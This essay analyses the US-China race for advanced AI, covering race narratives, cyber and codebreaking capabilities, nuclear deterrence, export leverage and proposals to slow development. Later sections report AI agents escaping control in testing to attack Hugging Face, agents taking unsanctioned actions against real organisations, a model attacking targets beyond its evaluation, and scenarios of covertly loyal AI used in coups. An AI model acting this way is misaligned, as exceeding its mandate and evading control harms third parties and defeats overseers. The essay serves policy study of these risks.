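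Computing power is the main constraint. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, June 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close a gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. In January, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Tang Jie had said that the overall gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed. Tang is an executive at a company that competes with American ones, so he had no obvious reason to say this unless he believed it, though it could also help him argue for more state support.

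### Whether the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the narrative of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a conclusion quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He thinks some of these actors believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would gain from subsidies and lighter regulation, as the US Air Force gained from the missile gap.

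The narrative rests on a belief that has American advocates, that whoever first automates AI research will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Their examples include the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". This hasn't happened so far, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are still close together and the best Chinese models are only some months behind. But nobody has fully automated AI research yet, which is when the lead is supposed to start growing by itself.

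Most of the statements Amadori and colleagues quote are in English, so their collection could easily miss Chinese equivalents. The Wire China criticises analysts who treat Beijing's focus on economic growth as a sign that the country isn't interested in AGI. Ties between the state and the laboratories also seem to be getting closer. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists a report from May that China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead an investment in DeepSeek, which would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese maker of language models.

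Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument still seems right about the Chinese government, which has neither a crash programme for superintelligence nor a public strategy for dominating the world with it. The argument describes Chinese companies less well now if it means that they have little interest in AGI. But companies can want AGI without wanting to rule the world with it. If jacquesthibs's impression is right and Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim still holds.

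Most of the evidence about Beijing is public, however, and outsiders would not be able to detect a secret programme until it needed a very large number of chips. The race narrative can also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that America is racing, and American officials have repeatedly said that their country is.

### Five races instead of one

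Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several contests. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, separates five races, a list that he takes from earlier work by Kahl, Mitre and Predd. The conduct of the two countries looks quite different in each:

| Race | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| To develop AGI | Companies pursue it openly and lead | Several laboratories pursue it; the state plan says "explore" |
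| To adopt AI across the economy | The government encourages it | The government's main priority |
| To dominate the global AI ecosystem | Exports AI to allies and sells some chips to China | Promotes open-source models |
| To use AI in the military and intelligence services | Uses commercial models for some intelligence work | Develops AI for unmanned systems |
| To avoid a race to the bottom on safety | Voluntary audits | Official warnings, but no call to slow down |

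The chip sales help China in the race to AGI, but they may help America in the race to dominate the ecosystem, because Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips have less reason to build their software around Chinese ones. American officials defended the sales partly on these grounds. So the loosening may show that the administration cares more about the ecosystem race, and doesn't necessarily mean that it has stopped racing to AGI.

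Jackson argues that a country can reach AGI first and still do worse. AGI brings benefits each year, but accidents and misuse reduce them. Suppose advanced AI brings a country 100 units of benefit a year. The leader starts now and loses 40 a year to accidents, while the laggard starts two years later, better prepared, and loses only 10. Six years after the leader starts, each has gained 360, and from then on the laggard is ahead.

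This is a good reason for a government to care about more than speed, but it assumes the leader's advantage stays at two years of benefits. If an intelligence explosion made the leader's annual benefits grow much faster than the laggard's, the laggard might never catch up. Jackson mainly considers futures between abundance and catastrophe, where his argument is strongest. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage would reply that the race to AGI determines the other four.

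### Whether competition is already raising risk tolerance

Risk tolerance is hard to observe, because a developer can run a larger risk without meaning to. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) provides the best evidence on the size of the risk. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from its models pursuing the wrong aims was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

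METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. If limited capability keeps the risk low, Anthropic's safety depends on a limit that its researchers are working to remove, and METR estimates that they are doing so about twice as fast as before. The review shows that safeguards haven't kept pace well enough for anyone outside the company to rely on them, though it doesn't show that Anthropic knowingly accepted more risk because of a rival.

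In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of its agents during its own safety testing, and they attacked Hugging Face. The attack is evidence that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but not that it had weakened them to get ahead of rivals.

Employees are more willing to blame competition. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best but says it isn't clearly on track to solve the problem.

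These statements come closest so far to the double-digit risk tolerance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect of governments. But Hubinger's figure covers AI from all developers, and his decision to stay doesn't mean he would accept a 10% risk in return for Anthropic winning, because he may think the risk would be higher if he left. A company full of people who reason this way can still end up in a race that most of them consider reckless.

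In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

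Holding back a finished model costs a company money, so doing so is some evidence of restraint. But a race to automate AI research rewards a company for using its best model internally, whether or not it sells access to anyone else. A laboratory could therefore become more cautious about releases while taking larger risks with internal use. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A better measure of a company's risk tolerance would be how much unsupervised research it lets its strongest models do, but outsiders have little information about that.

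Some decisions have gone the other way, sacrificing speed for caution. The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and Anthropic later delayed its next training run. A state or company willing to accept any risk to stay ahead would have done neither. So competition is probably reducing the time and attention given to safety, but its effect on how much danger people will knowingly accept is much less certain.

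### Which rival the companies are running from

Almost all of this evidence concerns pressure between companies. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing and didn't blame the Chinese state. An American laboratory's closest competitors are other American laboratories, which can take its customers, investors and staff within months, so OpenAI and Anthropic would still have most of their reasons to hurry if China stopped work on AI. Chinese companies also compete fiercely with one another for customers.

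Companies competing with each other have a reason to cut corners, and rivalry between states adds to the pressure mostly by giving governments a reason not to stop them. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Companies can use the same argument to ask for help. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

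The formula from Armstrong and colleagues shows how the two pressures could interact. A leader is secure against a rival only if its safety level is no higher than its lead divided by the rival's enmity. If the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of an American competitor with an enmity of 0.4, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese laboratory with an enmity of 0.8, the limits are 0.25 and 0.375 respectively. To be secure against both, the leader has to keep its safety level at or below 0.25.

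| Rivals still racing | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 75% |
| Only the Chinese laboratory | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Only the American competitor | 25% | 75% |
| Neither | 100% | 0% |

With these invented numbers, an agreement with China alone achieves nothing, because the American competitor is closer. Rules for American companies help only a little, because the Chinese laboratory is still close behind. If the Chinese laboratory were 0.6 behind, the same rules would cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 25%.

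This is the best argument for combining strict chip controls with strict safety rules at home, although a state that falls behind may also become more willing to take risks. Aschenbrenner argued similarly in 2024 that if America had a healthy lead, it could use part of it to work on safety. The administration has instead loosened the chip controls and relied on voluntary safety commitments, so it has neither protected the lead nor required companies to use it for safety.

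## Whether one state could use its lead in AI as a weapon

How much a government should give up to protect a lead in AI depends on what it could do with that lead. A lead could be a useful weapon without being decisive. For example, a state might be able to shut a rival's ports for a week or frighten a small neighbour, but still be unable to impose its will on another nuclear power. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would have to overcome every rival's defences, including nuclear retaliation, before any of them caught up.

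### Cyberattacks

Most software contains flaws that nobody has found yet. A state whose AI found them much faster than others could fix them might disable a rival's power grid, ports and military networks at once. Real cyberattacks have nearly always had limited effects, although people have predicted attacks on this scale for decades. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons: attackers can't confidently predict what an operation will do, secrecy rules hinder them, and few people are skilled enough to run sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts, which has constrained attackers most.

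There is now strong evidence that AI can supply much of this expertise. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks and simulated company networks. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's model succeeded at them 73% of the time. In three of ten attempts, the model also took over a small, weakly defended network, a task that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

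AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both OpenAI models broke through without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

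A real attack would be harder, because in the test AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But at that price, a state could afford thousands of attempts, so a shortage of skilled people would no longer limit it much.

It's less clear whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that attackers rely on deception and defenders on detection, and that language models are better at detection. He expects defenders to gain most in conflicts between states, because large organisations have more data for a defensive system to analyse. In one of his examples, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude in 2025 to automate 80% to 90% of an attack on about 30 targets, and most of the attempts failed.

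Maschmeyer wrote in April, before the strongest results. The models in the December test found routes that nobody had planted, which counts against his view that models struggle to do original work. But the test had no defenders to deceive, so it couldn't settle his main claim.

His argument also requires defenders to fix the flaws they find. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers to gain more because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. This seems plausible, since an attacker can let an agent break things while a hospital's security team has to keep the hospital running. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and attacks had not risen comparably. By late November the centre had seen "a marked rise", according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency,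 threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), though the centre said good security practice would prevent nearly all of it. So AI already seems to favour attackers against badly run networks, but nobody knows yet whether it also favours them against well-run ones.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, predicts that advanced AI will produce provably secure software early on, because models are already good at writing code and proving theorems. This may make cyberattacks easier to defend against, so a state with a lead in cyberattack might be tempted to attack before it lost that lead.

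Even a successful cyber campaign might not achieve much. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* quotes John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who points out that NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, did $10 billion of damage. That is about 0.03% of America's annual output. A hundred such attacks would cost about 3%, comparable to a bad recession, and probably wouldn't make a great power surrender.

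The total damage matters less if the attack comes at the start of a war. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon considers a state that could disable a rival's military communications while keeping its own secure. He thinks this could greatly strengthen the attacker's conventional forces, at least briefly. But the rival could probably hit back. In 2023, American investigators discovered that a Chinese operation called Volt Typhoon had been inside critical infrastructure in the United States for years, so a state doesn't need the best AI to threaten the leading state's power supply.

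### Codebreaking

A state that could break a rival's encryption could read the rival's secret messages, including any it had intercepted and stored years earlier, and might be able to forge new ones. Breaking the encryption might require only a mathematical idea and no manufacturing, so a lead in AI could produce a codebreaking advantage much faster than it could produce a larger navy.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography. This kind of encryption hides a secret in a grid of points with hundreds of dimensions, and governments are adopting it to withstand quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Ideally, the number of steps needed to break a code grows exponentially with the size of the problem $n$, for example as $2^n$.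 A quasi-polynomial algorithm might need about $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps. At $n=256$, the first formula gives $2^{256}$ steps and the second only $2^{64}$. (These formulas illustrate the difference in growth and don't describe an attack on any real system.)

A panel of cryptographers found that the algorithm doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards that use lattices. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. The US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The algorithm could help attackers, but the same model also produced the other three papers, which help defenders. They support the security of some lattice systems, as The Record explained in *AI 'encryption-breaking'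 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

The encryption that most people use today may be at greater risk. That same week, American officials urged a faster switch to the new standards because of separate, unpublished discoveries. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders can't check this without seeing the discoveries.

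A codebreaking advantage lasts only while the victim doesn't know about it. Anthropic published its algorithm, which ended any advantage it might have given. A government in a race could order a company to keep such a result secret, and rivals might go on using a broken code for years. But the government would have to act carefully on what it read, because obvious foreknowledge would show rivals that their code was broken.

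Some messages would stay safe whatever AI discovered. If two people exchange a list of random numbers on paper beforehand and use each number only once, no amount of computing can decode their messages. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with lists like this to protect nuclear command systems. Codebreaking could therefore give a state a large intelligence advantage, but is unlikely to give it control of a careful rival's nuclear weapons.

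### Finding submarines and stopping missiles

Nuclear deterrence works because enough of a state's weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how AI could weaken deterrence. Drones could constantly watch mobile missile launchers, and software could combine their images with other intelligence quickly enough to guide an attack. Sensors in narrow stretches of sea could detect passing submarines.

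Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such a strike. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that it could never test. A simple calculation shows how demanding this is:

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 targets | Chance of destroying all 300 targets |
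|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 74% |

If the attacker thinks retaliation would be ten times as bad as disarming its rival would be good, it should attack only if it is at least 91% sure of destroying every target. Even 99.9% reliability against each of 100 targets isn't quite enough. The defender can also add decoys, or choose its submarines' routes at random, which no AI could predict. Fearon relays a suggestion that America, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

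In the table, the attacker is assumed to succeed or fail against each target independently. But a cyberattack on the command system might disable every weapon at once, which probably makes it the most dangerous way to use AI against a nuclear state. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems more strictly from outside networks. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. His reply is persuasive if the defender prepares in time, but a state can fail to notice an intruder for years, as happened with Volt Typhoon.

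Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel with cheap decoys, and a state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia's worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances.

He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. But he warns against assuming that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, because then every defence looks useless and sensible policy becomes impossible.

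Fearon makes a strong case that a disarming strike wouldn't be reliable, but pursuing one could still be dangerous. Countermeasures take time to build, and submarines take years. If AI improved much faster than a state could change its forces, that state might be vulnerable for a while, or believe that it was. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think either could push it towards hair-trigger alert.

Such a state might also rely more on machines, as the vulnerable teams in the nuclear hacking game were inclined to. The *Texas National Security Review* article illustrates the danger with a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a malfunction and told his superiors so. A government that thought it had only minutes to launch might not leave anyone time to make that judgement.

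There is a little experimental evidence that AI doesn't automatically make crises worse. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises from 2023 in which 29 people with at least ten years' national security experience responded to a crisis between nuclear powers. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, and the other didn't. The two groups' first responses didn't differ significantly, and more than 60% of players in each group either combined military and non-military measures or used several non-military ones. But 29 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and none of them faced a rival whose AI might be able to disarm them.

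### Economic and military growth

AGI could do much of a country's work, so the leading state might outgrow every rival by enough to outspend them all. How soon this would matter depends on the growth rate. Suppose two economies start at the same size and the lagging state's economy grows by 3% a year.

| Leader's annual growth | Time until its economy is ten times as large as the laggard's |
|---|---|
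| 10% | 35 years |
| 30% | 10 years |
| 100% | 3.5 years |

No large economy has ever grown by 30% in a year. Even at that rate, the laggard would have years to copy the technology.

Weapons also take longer to build than software. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation all take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe's research on earlier general-purpose technologies as a reason to doubt that states can quickly turn AI into military dominance. If military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, slow progress in robotics could hold the leader back. Fearon adds that people have to build the factories and retrain the armed forces, and that they will disagree about thousands of decisions as they do so.

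New weapons could still win wars against weaker states. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he expects AI to help defenders more once both sides have it, since attackers have to cross open ground under much more accurate fire. AI may also help armies hide. The recommendations to the American military in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) include using AI for deception and to field large numbers of weapons.

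Growth would help a state even less against a nuclear power. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

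This suggests that a state with a large lead in AI could gain far more power over some countries than others. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and many would have to rely on an ally's willingness to risk nuclear war for them. The leader could gain a great deal of power over these countries without gaining control of Russia or China.

### Granting and refusing access

A state can also use AI as leverage by deciding who gets it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. An executive order that month had explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says the government was running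 a licensing system in practice.

After the withdrawal, any government whose hospitals or armed forces rely on American models has good reason to worry that Washington could cut them off, though the withdrawal doesn't show that America was trying to coerce another country. An American president could threaten to cut off access during a trade dispute, or offer the best models only to countries that supported American policy.

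The threat is only as strong as the gap between the model a country would lose and the best one it could still get. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit that gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that developers can't change or withdraw these models once people are using them. They can also be much cheaper. One long test on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though the cheaper models didn't get as far as the best Claude model.

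Most of the best open models are Chinese, and the export controls China proposed in October could restrict future ones. A country that switched from American to Chinese services might therefore become dependent on Beijing instead. It would be safer with models it had already downloaded, but would still need chips to run them.

Threatening to withhold access probably works best when a country doesn't expect it. Each threat gives other countries more reason to find alternatives, and withholding access costs the leader's companies money. The threat would be much stronger if the leader's newest model were the only one that could defend against AI cyberattacks. Even friendly countries might then have to accept American terms to protect their power grids.

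### Whether a lead would last

In AISI's tests of hacking ability, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, in most assessments, China is expected to match the newest American cyber capabilities in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. Such abilities are also no longer limited to experts, according to Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

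These comparisons understate the lead of a government that can use its companies' internal models. AISI compared released models, but OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have much stronger unreleased ones. AISI also tested the open models before anyone knew whether they could match the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

States that are behind have several ways to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence of diminishing returns to extra computing power and data, which would make it easier to follow the leader than to stay ahead. Companies can also train their models on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. And a state can steal the model. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, a company at level five can resist top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. Most experts put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level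 four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

A fixed lag would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by February 2026 AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that newer models have since exceeded that pace. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months is about one to one and a half doublings. By the end of the 17-month acceleration calculated earlier, the same lag would cover four and a half to six doublings of software quality.

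Theft could close much of that gap. In the same calculation, a laggard 4.5 months behind ends up with software about 30 times worse than the leader's. Stealing a copy only one month old would reduce that to about three times worse. To keep up, the laggard would need to go on stealing new versions and have enough chips to run them. Distillation would help only if the leader let outsiders use its newest models. The leader would therefore have good reason to keep its best systems secret while they were improving fastest.

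Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how large a lead would have to be. Perhaps no single step up in AI capability is enough to give a state power over everyone at the level below, though people often imagine one. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Even an intelligence explosion might then fail to give the leader a decisive advantage, because rivals could sabotage it and the leader might lose control of its own systems.

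They don't regard this as conclusive, and neither theft nor sabotage would be reliable against a short, secret acceleration. The better reason to doubt a decisive advantage is that the leader's AI would have to improve very quickly, stay secret, stay under control, and overcome nuclear deterrence before rivals adapted. If each of these four conditions had an even chance of being met, and they were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be about 6%. The true figure could be higher because they aren't independent. For example, an AI clever enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent would probably also be good at keeping secrets.

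Even a 6% chance of being dominated by a rival would worry most leaders, but it would be a poor reason for an expensive and dangerous race.

### Power at home

A government with AI powerful enough to dominate other states could probably dominate its own citizens more easily. It already has a police force and legal authority over them, and they have no nuclear weapons to deter it.

Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outact everyone else. Rulers today need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and some of those people will refuse or tell a journalist. If AI systems did these jobs, a ruler would need the consent of far fewer people. Someone with secret access to a better model than everyone else's might also use it to persuade judges, generals or legislators.

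Fearon cites *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project could create an AI workforce loyal only to them. The loyalty could be hard to detect, so colleagues might realize too late that the systems did not serve the country.

Keeping the best models secret helps protect a lead from foreign spies, but it also keeps those models from the courts, legislators and journalists who might check the government. Chan and colleagues suggest that letting models spread could help preserve checks on power, though it would also give up some of the lead. The June withdrawal showed that the American government can take a model away from the public quickly. It may have had good reasons that time, but the same power would be useful to a president who wanted the best AI for himself.

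Citizens should therefore value their own state's victory less than its leader does. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a state values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If there were a 20% chance that the leader would use that success to become a dictator, and citizens thought that outcome as bad as a disaster, they would value success at only 0.8. The leader, who would decide whether to race, might still value it at 1.

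### Whether the state would control the weapon

A state must also be able to aim its weapon and stop it. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test. AISI's *Incident Report* says AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, so an ordinary user would be less likely to see this behaviour. But a military that wanted a cyber weapon would probably remove similar filters.

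AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later test in which nothing could reach the real world. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a security evaluation, but the model attacked targets outside that evaluation, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra is also one of the two models that defeated Zero Energy. A system that can break into a well-protected network has a better chance of escaping the network it runs on, though one model isn't enough to show that more skilled systems are generally less obedient.

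Such a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. If a state's AI attacked a rival's command network without orders, the rival would have little reason to believe the attack was an accident. The state could reduce this danger by having people approve each step, but this would slow its attacks, and speed is much of what makes AI useful as a cyber weapon.

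## The case for slower development, and the case against it

A state that races to superintelligence runs large risks for a prize it might not be able to use. That is a good reason not to race, but slowing down has drawbacks and dangers too. Some people who take the risks of AI seriously still think going faster, or at least getting further ahead, would be safer.

### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race to superintelligence, the United States could lose to China, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but losing control of the AI could wipe out the gains from winning.

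A state benefits from winning the race only if it also avoids war and keeps control of its AI. Suppose it has a 60% chance of finishing first, a 90% chance of avoiding war and an 80% chance of keeping control. If these are independent, its chance of achieving all three is only 43%.

Racing probably lowers the chance of keeping control of AI. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and to draw money and staff away from it. A race would also make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety, and the secrecy around it would make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

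Having many developers adds to the danger even if all are careful. Each must judge whether its own system is safe, and the least cautious judgement can decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous design was safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one went ahead.

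But a 43% chance of a usable victory is a bad bet only if the alternative is better. If China is racing anyway, America could hold back and still lose, and a Chinese system that escapes control could still harm it. The argument therefore depends heavily on Rendall and colleagues' claim that China isn't clearly racing to superintelligence, which is truer of the Chinese government than of some Chinese laboratories. If the claim is right, an American sprint could turn China into the rival it was meant to beat. If not, the three risks are still a strong reason to seek an agreement, but a weaker reason for America to slow down alone.

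### What extra time would buy

Safety research is the most obvious use of extra time. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Gould and Bostock, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), quote his view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks many years would be needed, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Both estimates are guesses, but the difference between them matters a great deal for whether one country could slow down alone.

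Safety research can help even without an agreement. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues think each has a reason to share its findings. The United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Time also lets people act on warning signs. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company published its technical report on 26 August. If an investigation takes six weeks, software quality would go through a third of a doubling in that time at the start of the 17-month acceleration calculated earlier, and more than two doublings at the end. At that pace, the company might have replaced the system before anyone could explain what had gone wrong with it.

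Institutions usually adapt even more slowly than that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying after the attack that AI development may have to slow to give "enough time for society to harden". In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies call for the option to gain time for security measures and stronger oversight. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also force laboratories to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries, which might make it harder for one leader to use AI to seize control.

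The last benefit of slowing down is less fear of sudden defeat. In the earlier calculation, a state that starts one doubling behind ends up five behind. At the old pace it would stay one behind, so it would have less reason to gamble or attack. This benefit doesn't depend on researchers discovering anything in the time they gain.

The others depend on how people use the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that companies should use it for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing". A company that used a pause to prepare its next training run would gain very little safety.

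### Slowing the leader or slowing everyone

If only the leader slows down, it can't gain much more time than the length of its lead. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is nine months and America halves its pace. China catches up after 18 months, during which America makes nine months' progress, so America gains nine months, the same as if it had stopped completely for nine months.

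The true gain could be larger, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to copy. But it would be smaller if America wanted to keep part of its lead. So if America slowed down alone, it might gain close to the year or two that Amodei wants, especially if chip controls lengthened its lead, but it couldn't gain many years.

This is why Lifland wants a deal with China. He would have America pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a slowdown would indeed need both countries, and Anthropic's call for one is part of a strategy that strengthens the company's market position. Both points could be true, since a company can gain from a rule that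 also benefits everyone else.

A slowdown that binds every state leaves their order in the race unchanged. The leader therefore gives up much less than it would by slowing down alone, but a state that is behind may see the joint slowdown as a way to keep it in second place.

### Slowing all AI or only automated research

A government could try to slow AI in general, or only the use of AI to build better AI. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the second, with tools to pace "automated AI development". People could then keep using existing models in hospitals and laboratories while the feedback loop of AI building better AI slowed.

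Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that when a company finishes a much more capable model, it should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days with each new frontier model. The wait applies only to capabilities research, so a company could use a new model for safety research immediately.

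Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits on training based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would cross each limit only after they had got better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

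Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn one into a system that fully automates AI research. If so, a limit on pretraining could hold back models that people want for other work while barely slowing the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They still support the limit because it would create a standard that companies could extend later.

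### How much time a delay buys

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. He also said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to work such as alignment.

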